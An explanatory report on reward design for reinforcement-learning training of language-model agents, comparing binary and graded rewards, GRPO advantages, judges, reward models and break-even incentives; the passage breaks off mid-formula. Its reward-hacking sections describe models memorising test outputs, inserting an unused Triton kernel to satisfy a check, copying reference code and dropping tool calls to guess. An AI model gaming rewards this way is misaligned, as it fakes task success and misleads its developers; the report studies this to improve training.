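# Rewarding suboptimal and optimal answers differently when training language-model agents

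## What does it mean to reward a suboptimal answer differently from an optimal one?

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method heavily for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a search engine. The score often has only two values, 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. The alternative is to grade results by quality, so that a partly good attempt changes the model differently from a fully good one.

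Suppose an agent makes four attempts at writing a program that must pass ten tests. The first program crashes, the second passes six tests, the third passes all ten but runs slowly, and the fourth passes all ten and runs fast. A binary reward, which has one value for success and one for everything else, gives them 0, 0, 1 and 1. It doesn't distinguish the program that passes six tests from the one that crashes, or the fast program from the slow one. A graded reward has more than two values, ordered by the quality of the result, and might give 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.

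Both kinds of reward are used in practice. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) uses binary rewards for every domain in its dataset, and code gets a 1 only if it passes all test cases. The reward in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) is closer to the graded version above. It is −1.5 for output in the wrong format, −0.5 for a "no entity" error (presumably a program that lacks the required function), and 0 for failing any test. Programs that pass every test get a reward based on speed, from 1 for the slowest to as much as 2 for the fastest.

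### How a reward changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model itself as the policy, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. Because the model samples from that distribution, the same prompt can produce a program that crashes one time and a program that works the next.

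A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical rollout. The model writes text until it completes a search query, generation halts, a retriever adds the passages it finds to the model's context, and generation resumes. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on turns or tokens. A verifier, which is a program or model that checks a result and returns the reward, then computes one number between 0 and 1 from the final answer alone. Agent training can also reward intermediate progress. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form with one reward for completing the task and another for progress at individual steps.

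A test suite returns a number but doesn't show which words the model should have written instead. Policy-gradient methods therefore learn from the model's own samples. For each rollout, the algorithm computes the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that rollout more probable. It multiplies that direction by the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus a baseline, and averages the results over all the rollouts. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Without a baseline, the six-test program's reward of 0.3 would push the model toward that program even if every other rollout in the batch scored higher.

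The baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G rollouts on the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

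$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation within the group. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. Group sizes vary a lot: the *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 outputs per question, and Jayadas and colleagues sampled five.

For the four programs, the formula gives the following.

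| Rollout | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Passes 6 of 10 tests | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.53 |
| Passes all 10, slow | 1 | +1 | 0.7 | +0.53 |
| Passes all 10, fast | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.31 |

The 0.3 is partial credit, a reward above the minimum for a result that is not fully correct. The update still makes the six-test program less likely, but by less than it does the program that crashed. If the other three rollouts had all crashed, the same 0.3 would have been the best score in the group, and the update would have made the six-test program more likely.

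A binary reward gives four zeros in that second case. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Jayadas and colleagues point out that this happens however many of the rollouts were wrong, because the update depends on the spread of rewards inside the group. A binary reward also provides no signal when all four programs pass, even if one is ten times as fast as the rest.

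### Two meanings of "suboptimal"

The six-test program and the slow program are suboptimal in different ways. The six-test program is only partly correct because it fails some requirement. The slow program meets every requirement, so it is valid, but a better program exists. A reward can grade one kind of shortfall and ignore the other, so it matters which kind "suboptimal" refers to.

Many answers in question answering are partly correct. Jayadas and colleagues compare exact match, which gives a score of 1 only when the answer matches a reference answer word for word, with token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Leiden University", the answer "Leiden" has precision 1 and recall 1/2,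 so its F1 is 2/3. The answer "Oxford University" gets 1/2, although it names the wrong university. A partial score is therefore not enough to tell whether an answer is nearly right or only shares words with the right answer.

When a task accepts many answers of differing quality, an answer can be valid but suboptimal. In the code task of *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model receives a working C++ program and has to make it faster. A rollout that fails any test gets 0, however fast it runs. A rollout that passes is rewarded by its speedup, which is how many times as fast as the original it runs, with no upper limit. A model that copies the input program always gets 1, which the paper describes as a "safe but suboptimal shortcut".

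A model trained with a reward that ignores this second kind of difference can produce correct but suboptimal answers. When *RLPF* (2026) rewarded correctness alone, the model solved many tasks, but a large fraction of its correct programs were slower than the baseline program. On one Python task, the correctness-only reward led to a correct program slightly slower than the baseline, while a reward that also graded speed led to one faster than the baseline.

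Adding speed to the reward does not reliably produce faster programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) regard training on hidden tests as established and training on execution time as much harder. Noisy timing, sparse rewards and instability in GRPO can overwhelm the speed signal. The programs are then barely faster, and more of them can fail.

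### What "reward routing" refers to

Reward routing here means sorting rollouts into classes by quality and giving each class its own reward or update weight. An update weight scales how strongly a rollout changes the model. The four-branch code reward (−1.5, −0.5, 0, or 1 to 2) is a simple case, since the class of the result decides which rule sets the reward.

The phrase has no settled meaning, and searching for it mostly turns up other things. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, use "routing" to mean choosing which reward model (a network trained to predict preferences) scores an answer. Their system picks one from a pool for each query, because different reward models are reliable on different queries. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) has a related usage, in which the system sends each sample to the verifier suited to its task, such as a rule-based checker for mathematics.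 In both cases, routing determines which model or verifier grades an answer, but not whether a mediocre answer gets a different reward from an excellent one.

A larger literature uses "LLM routing" to mean choosing which language model handles a query. *Router-R1* (2025) describes a conventional router as one that assigns each query to a single model in one decision. The two subjects can be confused because a single paper may involve both. *ReCal* (2026), for example, concerns the rewards for training such a router, with separate components for the correctness of the answer and for how often the router calls outside models.

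The closest published usage to this report's is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *PathRouter*. They sort a search agent's rollouts into four categories by whether the answer is correct and whether the agent retrieved the right evidence. They then scale the GRPO advantage by a weight that depends on the category. They call the wider family of such methods "sample routing".

### Reward hacking and stalling

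Passing ten tests doesn't prove that a program works on every input, which is what the developer wants. A reward based on those tests is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the real goal. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even so-called verifiable rewards are usually proxies, since unit tests are incomplete and checks on mathematical answers rarely examine the steps.

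Training on a proxy can go wrong in two ways that seem superficially similar, because in both the model fails to produce the best answer.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the designers' goal. In the example, a program could recognise the ten test inputs and print stored answers. It would pass every test, run fast and get the full reward of 1, but it would be useless on any other input. The fault lies in the verifier, which rewards behaviour the designers didn't want.

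Stalling, which can happen without such a fault, is slow or halted progress because the policy has concentrated on mediocre answers. Suppose the policy starts out producing the crash 50% of the time, the six-test program 29.9%, the slow program 20% and the fast program 0.1%. With the graded rewards above, the average reward is about 0.23. Shang and colleagues show that in the simplest setting, where training on one output teaches the model nothing about the others, the push on each output equals its probability times its advantage (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The push is 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.094, for the slow program and 0.001 × 0.77, or about 0.0008, for the fast program. Although the fast program has the larger advantage, its push is less than a hundredth of the slow program's and also well below the six-test program's, which is about 0.02.

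So the slow program takes over. Once nearly every rollout in a group is the slow program, the scores are equal and the updates shrink to almost nothing. This happens even though every grade was accurate, including the slow program's 0.7. Shang and colleagues prove that such a mediocre output can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best output is rare enough at the start.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) formally defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than a base policy, which for a language model would naturally be the model before this training. This definition includes the policy that memorises test answers but not the stalled policy, which now writes a correct program nearly every time instead of one time in five. It is narrower than ordinary usage. If the original model had never written a working program, memorising the tests would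 leave its true reward at zero, no lower than before, and would not count as hacking. The looser definition, proxy gain that fails the designers' goal, includes that case too.

Both failures occur in real systems. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) is about training models to write kernels (small programs for graphics processors) in the Triton language. An earlier project had given zero reward to any code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. The model responded by including a kernel that it never called, which is plain hacking. *Dr. Kernel* also reports a separate problem called "lazy optimization", in which the code lacks a real speedup and checks for hacking alone don't help.

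The boundary between reward hacking and a suboptimal answer can depend on the goal. *Dr. Kernel* lists copying the reference implementation as an example of hacking, while *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats copying the input program as a suboptimal shortcut. If the goal is to get a Triton kernel written at all, a reward for copying the existing code is a flaw that the model can exploit, so copying is hacking. If the goal is a faster program and the reward is the speedup, a reward of 1 for a copy correctly reflects that the program got no faster, so copying is suboptimal, and a model that keeps doing it has stopped improving.

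Grading therefore raises the questions of whether it helps the model learn to produce the best answers or leads it to settle for suboptimal ones, and whether it makes cheating easier or harder.

There are reasonable arguments both that partial credit encourages cheating and that it discourages it. Yang and colleagues argue that every component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. For example, if 0 is the correct output for six of the ten tests, a program that always prints 0 receives partial credit of 0.3 but would receive nothing under a binary reward.

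Leaving distinctions out isn't always safe either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot for which a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. A simplified reward gives 1 for any room. The robot then gets 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom but only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined (3 versus 2.5).

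## Where do the grades come from?

In the cleaning example, someone had already put a value on each room. Developers who train language models rarely have such values, so they need a rule that turns a result into a number. In some optimisation problems, the result is already a number, such as the speedup of a program. For most tasks, the developer has to pick a substitute: how far a program got before it failed, how many words an answer shares with a reference, how close a numerical answer is to the correct one, or what score another model assigns. These substitutes measure quality imperfectly, and they go wrong in different ways.

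### Stages of execution

One simple way to grade a program is by how far it gets before it fails. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early system for training code models with reinforcement learning, used four grades.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compile error | −1.0 |
| Runtime error | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

Most of the reward range still depends on passing every test. The reward rises by 0.7 from code that doesn't compile to code that fails a test, and by another 1.3 for code that passes them all.

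A program with a negative reward can still become more likely, because Le and colleagues subtract the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by choosing the most probable token at every step. If the baseline stops with a runtime error, a program that runs but fails a test has a relative reward of −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so the update makes it more likely. If the baseline passes every test, the same program gets −0.3 − 1 = −1.3. Of the variants they compared, training without the baseline lowered accuracy most, because it penalised every incorrect program, including those that improved on what the model usually wrote.

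The levels depend on when a program fails, which can be a poor guide to how much of it is wrong. One stray space can cause an indentation error in Python and give an otherwise correct program the lowest level. A program that only prints a constant, whatever the input, runs cleanly and gets −0.3. The −0.3 level is also broad. Problems in the main benchmark have about 21 tests each, and a program that fails one test gets the same reward as a program that fails them all. Rewarding programs for the share of tests they pass would separate those cases.

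### Overlap with a reference answer

For short text answers, the choice is often between exact match and token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose the reference is "New York City" and the model answers "New York". Exact match gives 0. Precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. That seems a fair grade if the question was where the United Nations has its headquarters.

But "York City", an English football club, also gets 0.8, and "Not New York City" gets 0.86, because F1 doesn't account for meaning or negation. Partial credit from F1 is easiest to defend when wrong answers rarely share words with the right one.

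Programs don't meet that condition. Changing "<" to "<=" can break a program while leaving almost every token the same, and a correct program that uses a different algorithm may share few tokens with the reference. Le and colleagues therefore decided against using token overlap as a reward. They cited earlier studies in which it correlated poorly with whether programs worked.

### Numerical closeness

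Numerical answers can be graded by their distance from the correct number. In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026) trained small models on grade-school word problems with a reward of 4.0 for the correct number and 1.5 for a number within 10% of it. A missing or unreadable answer got −0.5, and other wrong numbers presumably got 0.

A close answer doesn't always come from nearly correct reasoning. Suppose 25 people buy tickets at $12 each and the group pays a $15 booking fee, for a total of $315. A model that overlooks the fee answers 300, which is 5% off, and gets 1.5. If it instead sets up the problem correctly but miscalculates 12 times 25 as 400, it answers 415, which is 32% off, and gets nothing. A lucky guess of 310 would also get 1.5.

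The chance of earning partial credit also depends on the size of the correct answer. If the correct answer is a whole number below 10, no other whole number lies within 10% of it, so partial credit is almost impossible to earn. If the correct answer is 2,000, every number from 1,800 to 2,200 qualifies. Grading by closeness makes more sense for estimation tasks, such as forecasting demand, where an answer with a smaller error is better.

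Chawla and colleagues also add up to 3.5 to the reward for formatting and visible calculation steps. A near miss with full marks for these can therefore total 5.0, while a correct answer without the required tags or steps gets 4.1. They compared training algorithms using the same reward in every run, so we can't tell from the results whether the 1.5 for near misses helped.

### Judges and rubrics

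A proof has no final number to compare, and even where a number exists, flawed reasoning can reach it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model as the verifier for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It assigns one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
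- 0 for a fatal logical error or a critical gap

The middle score is for proofs that need repair. Pass-or-fail grading would have to group them with either correct proofs or proofs that need replacing.

To train the verifier, mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's. Calling a fatally flawed proof perfect earns 0, and giving it 0.5 earns 0.5. The weakness of this formula is that it checks only the score. A verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws that supposedly justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and support the score, and they multiplied its rating into the reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in scoring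 accuracy. Since the meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and the rating, some of that rise may be the verifier learning what the meta-verifier likes.

The model that writes the proofs must also grade them. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a rating of the self-assessment. The totals below assume that the written analysis is otherwise faultless.

| Proof | Admits its flaws | Claims to be perfect |
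|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed (0) | 0.24 | 0 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Complete (1) | – | 1 |

Admitting flaws in a proof always increases the reward, but never by as much as writing a better proof does. A proof with minor errors still gets a higher reward when the model overrates it than a failed proof gets when the model admits that it failed.

Tasks such as writing a report have several requirements, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria against which a judge scores an answer. The judge can mark each criterion as met or not met, or may also have the option of "partially met". *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) argues for at least three grades per criterion: 0, 0.5 and 1. It treats a pass-or-fail verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, answers with hidden scores of 0.4, 0.55 and 0.6 get one fail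 and two passes. Moving each score four times as far from the cutoff gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, but the verdicts stay the same, so they don't show whether an answer passed narrowly or comfortably. A third grade adds a second cutoff. If that cutoff is 0.8, the best answer crosses it with a score of 0.9 but not with 0.6.

Cole built 14 such stretches from one judge's scores on mathematics and science answers. All 14 were detectable with three grades but not with pass-or-fail verdicts. However, his statistical model fitted those two datasets only approximately and failed on a third, HealthBench. His argument shows that binary verdicts discard information, but not that models learn more from three grades.

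A judge also has to be able to use the extra grades. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to rate how native-like responses were in 47 language varieties, using detailed rubrics for a scale of 1 to 5. On macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the five grades, the models scored between 22% and 32% when they rated one response at a time and between 29% and 39% when they rated two side by side. Human raters agreed closely (0.84 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the rubrics were clear enough to apply. Training a judge on the human ratings helped considerably. But when Whitehouse and colleagues used a trained judge to improve another model, language-model raters reported a gain 0.6 points larger than human raters did.

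### Reward models trained on degrees of preference

A judge writes out a grade, whereas a reward model outputs a number directly. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ at

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The rewards are continuous, but the labels behind them are binary. "Slightly better" and "significantly better" both count as a win.

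*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Its model learns rewards together with thresholds that divide the reward difference between two responses into ordered levels. For example, if "slightly better" covers differences from 0.5 to 1.5 and two responses differ by 1, the probability of that label is σ(1.5 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1), or about 0.24. Training raises the probability of the labels people gave.

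They trained both kinds of reward model, plain Bradley–Terry and ordinal, from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset with seven levels from −3 to +3. They then tested the models on RewardBench, which contains pairs of responses where the better one is known. The plain Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors and the ordinal model made 282. The mean error margin, which is how much higher the worse response scored when the model got a pair wrong, fell from 3.827 to 0.501.

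The drop in errors is the more convincing result, because it depends only on which response scored higher. The margins are in raw reward units, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the size of a unit. The ordinal method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small, so some of the drop in margin may come from the smaller scale. That part of the drop would make no difference in GRPO, which removes the scale by dividing by the standard deviation.

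Plain Bradley–Terry is also a weak baseline, since it ignores degrees of preference. Compared with older methods that use those degrees more crudely, such as by weighting strong preferences more heavily, the same ordinal method had the best RewardBench average in three of six combinations of model and dataset. It also does not recover the levels precisely. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time.

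### Combining a reward model with a verifier

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-based verifiers and a reward model on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to grade automatically. The strictest rule-based verifier accepted 0.3% of incorrect answers but only 10.1% of correct ones. The best rule-based verifier accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no incorrect ones. The reward model, with a low threshold for acceptance, accepted 91.7% of correct answers but also 46.4% of incorrect ones.

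Tao and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both rewards by taking a weighted average, and report that this made training unstable. The average can rank a wrong answer above a right one, even when the verifier has scored both correctly. Suppose the weights are equal and the reward model's scores are not rescaled. A wrong answer that the reward model scores at 6 gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, and a right answer that it scores at 2 gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The update then favours the wrong answer.

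Their method, HERO, lets the verifier choose a range and the reward model choose a position inside it:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha m & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta m & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

Here m is the reward model's score, rescaled so that the lowest answer in each class gets 0 and the highest gets 1. With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so every rejected answer gets less than every accepted one, whatever the reward model's scores.

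The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on easily checked problems. In the weighted averages, the verifier had 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight.

| Reward | Four easily checked benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Weighted averages | 55.9–58.7 | 60.2–61.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted averages had final scores close to those of the verifier alone, so naive blending gained almost nothing. These scores are weaker evidence that blending destabilised training. The clearest collapse came from using the reward model alone on problems that are hard to verify. The average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

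In HERO, the reward model can still have a large influence when the verifier rejects every answer in a group. The rewards then differ only because of the reward model, and standard GRPO divides those differences by their own small standard deviation. Four evenly spaced rewards from −0.05 to 0.05 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, about as large as for a group that spans the range from 0 to 1. The extra signal seems to have helped in these experiments. Grading only the rejected answers raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 62.2% to 68.4%, compared with 65.2% from grading only the accepted ones. But widening the range from ±0.05 to ±0.2 lowered accuracy on the easily checked benchmarks, where the verifier was reliable, from 62.0% to 59.4%.

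### Noise on finer scales

Rule-based grades are at least repeatable. F1 gives "York City" 0.8 every time, so the error is systematic and scoring the answer again won't reveal it. A judge can also give the same answer different grades on different occasions, and a finer scale gives it more grades to vary between. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to the wording of their instructions, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Nineteen judges rated coherence on a five-point scale, and changes in wording lowered their consistency score by 0.181. Collapsing the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3) reduced the loss by 59%, to 0.074.

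More disagreements don't necessarily make the reward noisier, because each one may be smaller. On a five-point scale scaled to run from 0 to 1, a one-grade difference changes the reward by 0.25, whereas flipping a binary verdict changes it by 1.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared grades from six language models with those from twelve human raters. Agreement between models and humans was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100, so it did not fall steadily as the range widened. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the experiment tested the range of numbers, not the number of available grades. The task mattered far more than the scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, the models' agreement with one another was 0.969 for judging whether sentences mean the same thing and 0.573 for judging summaries.

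The training algorithm can turn small grading errors into large updates. Suppose four answers are equally good. A binary judge passes all of them, so every advantage is zero and the answers cause no update. A judge with a hundred-point scale might give 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, here 0.007, and so assigns advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 to meaningless differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise. When the answers are close in quality, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by the spread magnifies it. In an experiment with a learned reward model, dropping that division improved output quality and diversity.

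Binary rewards limit this magnification. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is between 0.33 and 0.5, unless it is zero, in which case there is no update. The standard deviation of fractional rewards has no such lower limit. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films and other titles, using the replies that several people had given to each request. One possible reward for a title is the share of those people who named it. If only one list in a group of eight contains a title that anyone named, its advantage is 2.65 whether one person in 40 named the title or all 40 did, so a single vote can count 40 times as much as it should. They treat this 40-fold case as a worst case. One of their runs with such averaged rewards diverged, but another, with a control on the length of the lists, trained normally.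 *RAGEN-2* (2026) contains a related proof for agents that, under GRPO's normalisation, the minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards on a task.

Finer grades can still improve training despite their noise. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares ratings from 0 to 10 with true-or-false verdicts as training rewards, keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight training settings and better test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. They did better in seven of the eight comparisons that used the more capable judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and in three of the other eight.

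## How much can a suboptimal answer earn before it pays to settle for it?

Even if the grades have no noise and rank every answer correctly, the policy with the highest expected reward may never try for the best answer, because trying can fail.

Suppose an agent can either submit a safe partial answer, which earns p, or attempt the full answer, which earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The attempt has an expected reward of q, so settling for the partial answer is better whenever p is greater than q. If q is 0.3, settling has the higher expected reward when the partial answer earns 0.5, but attempting the full answer does when the partial answer earns 0.2. In both cases the full answer earns the most and failure the least, and only the size of the partial reward differs. Under a binary reward, the partial answer earns nothing, so attempting the full answer is better whenever it has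 any chance of success.

Failed attempts often earn something too. If a failed attempt earns f, settling pays when

$$p > q + (1-q)f$$

With q = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the attempt is worth 0.44, so settling for a partial answer worth 0.5 is still better. With f = 0.4, it is worth 0.58, so trying is better even though p hasn't changed. Penalizing failure makes settling more attractive. If f = −0.5, the attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so even an answer that earns nothing is the better choice.

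Writing s for the reward of full success and solving for q gives the break-even probability, above which the attempt pays:

$$q^* = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

The numerator is the reward the agent risks. An agent that saves its working program before trying to speed it up risks nothing, because it can submit the saved version if the attempt fails. In that case f = p, so the break-even probability is zero.

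Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves q* unchanged. Changing the relative spacing between the rewards for each grade can change q* a lot, even if their order stays the same. The table applies the formula to rewards from the previous two sections.

| Reward | Safe option | Attempt: success / failure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
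| The four-program example | Slow correct program, 0.7 | Fast program, 1 / crash, 0 | 70% |
| *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* | Slowest correct program, 1 | Fastest program, 2 / fails a test, 0 | 50% |
| *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | Copy of the input, 1 | Four times as fast, 4 / fails a test, 0 | 25% |
| *CodeRL* | Runs but fails a test, −0.3 | Passes every test, 1 / runtime error, −0.6 | 19% |
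| HERO | Best rejected answer, 0.05 | Worst accepted answer, 0.95 / worst rejected answer, −0.05 | 10% |

With the earlier grade of 0.7 for a slow program, a model that can reliably write the slow program should try for the fast one only if it would succeed more than 70% of the time. The speedup reward favours ambitious attempts more, because a rewrite that would run ten times as fast is worth trying at any success rate above 10%.

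Settling is sometimes the right choice. If a slow program is worth 70% as much to the user as a fast one, and a broken program is worth nothing, the user should also prefer the slow program to a 60% chance of a fast one and a 40% chance of a broken one. Settling becomes a problem when the developer chose a reward of 0.7 only because it lies between 0 and 1. The calculation also treats q as fixed; whether practice would raise it is a separate question about learning.

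### An agent that stopped calling its tools

Pang (2026), in *WeaveAgent*, reports a case where this kind of calculation matched what happened in training. The agent is a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about satellite images thousands of pixels wide. It can answer some questions from a reduced copy of the image, but others, such as how many ships are at berth, need a tool that works on the full-resolution original.

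Pang's first reward weighted a correct answer at 1.0, the right choice of tool at 0.3 and correct formatting at 0.1. On questions that needed a tool, a model that didn't call one still got a tool score of 0.2 instead of the full score. Earlier supervised training had taught the model to write a tool call and stop, so even when it made a correct call, it gave no answer and missed the largest part of the reward.

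| Output on a question that needs a tool | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool call | 0.35 | 2.25 |
| Wrong tool call | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Direct answer, correct | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Direct answer, wrong | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Let a be the model's accuracy when it answers such questions without a tool. Under the first reward, answering directly earns 0.11 + a on average, which exceeds the 0.35 for a correct call once a passes 0.24. The break-even formula, (0.35 − 0.11) / (1.11 − 0.11), gives the same figure. Pang measured an accuracy of 0.285, so guessing earned about 0.40 on average. Here the developer wanted the safe option, the tool call, but its reward was lower than the average for guessing, even though more than 70% of guesses were wrong.

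During training with this reward, the average output shrank to 16–25 tokens. A typical tool call took 70 to 80 tokens, so the model had largely stopped calling tools. When only the answer was rewarded, so that a bare tool call always earned zero, outputs shrank to fewer than 10 tokens.

Pang made three changes to reverse the incentive:

- removed the consolation score for not calling a tool
- raised the weight on tool choice from 0.3 to 1.0
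- split the formatting score into two halves, one for a well-formed answer and one for a well-formed call, and weighted it at 0.5

The revised reward also gives a correct call the full 1.0 for the answer, because the tool will supply it. A correct call now earns 2.25, while answering directly earns 0.25 + a, which is at most 1.25 even if the model is always right.

Removing the consolation score alone would have raised the break-even accuracy from 0.24 to 0.30, just above the model's accuracy of 0.285. Increasing the tool weight alone would have raised it to 0.80, and making both changes would have raised it to 1. The formatting change adds the same 0.20 to a correct call and to a direct answer, so it doesn't affect this comparison. The automatic credit for the answer widens the gap but isn't needed for the reversal.

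With the revised reward, outputs stayed at 165–180 tokens. That run also started from a different model, which Pang had first trained on prompts in the same format as the evaluation, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The model improved only slightly from its starting point. It made the right decision about tools on 91.4% of 1,000 test questions, up from 90.5%, and its answer accuracy rose from 24.3% to 25.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.35). Both before and after the run, it called the correct tool on 323 of the 400 questions that needed one. The gain in tool decisions came entirely from nine fewer unnecessary calls on the other 600 questions. Based on this single training run, the revised reward seems to have preserved tool use that supervised training had already taught.

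The automatic credit also has a weakness, because it rewards the model for an answer it hasn't given. The model answered only 2.5% of the tool questions correctly when the evaluation didn't return the tool's output to it, and 42.5% when Pang supplied outputs built from the image annotations. A correct tool call earns 2.25 in both cases, although guessing would have served the user better in the first.

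### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Lowering the grade for partial work makes settling less attractive, but it also weakens the signal that distinguishes some progress from none. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. It applies to steps within a task. The developer assigns each state s, such as the current contents of an agent's files, a number Φ(s) called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns, on top of any ordinary reward,

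$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. Nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues, and the extra reward is then just the change in potential.

According to the theorem, these extra rewards don't change which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

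Without the subtraction, an agent can gain reward by going back and forth. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) explains the theorem with a simplified bicycle problem in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1, and the rider can collect more reward by repeating it forever than by reaching the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, the step back also loses 3, so the round trip loses 2, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered the full version of this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

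The same cancellation happens along any sequence of steps. Suppose an agent is writing a program, the potential is the share of ten tests that the program passes, and after successive edits it passes 0, 4, 3 and 6 tests. The extra rewards are +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3. They add up to 0.6, the last potential minus the first, because each potential in between is added once and subtracted once. With γ = 1 and N steps,

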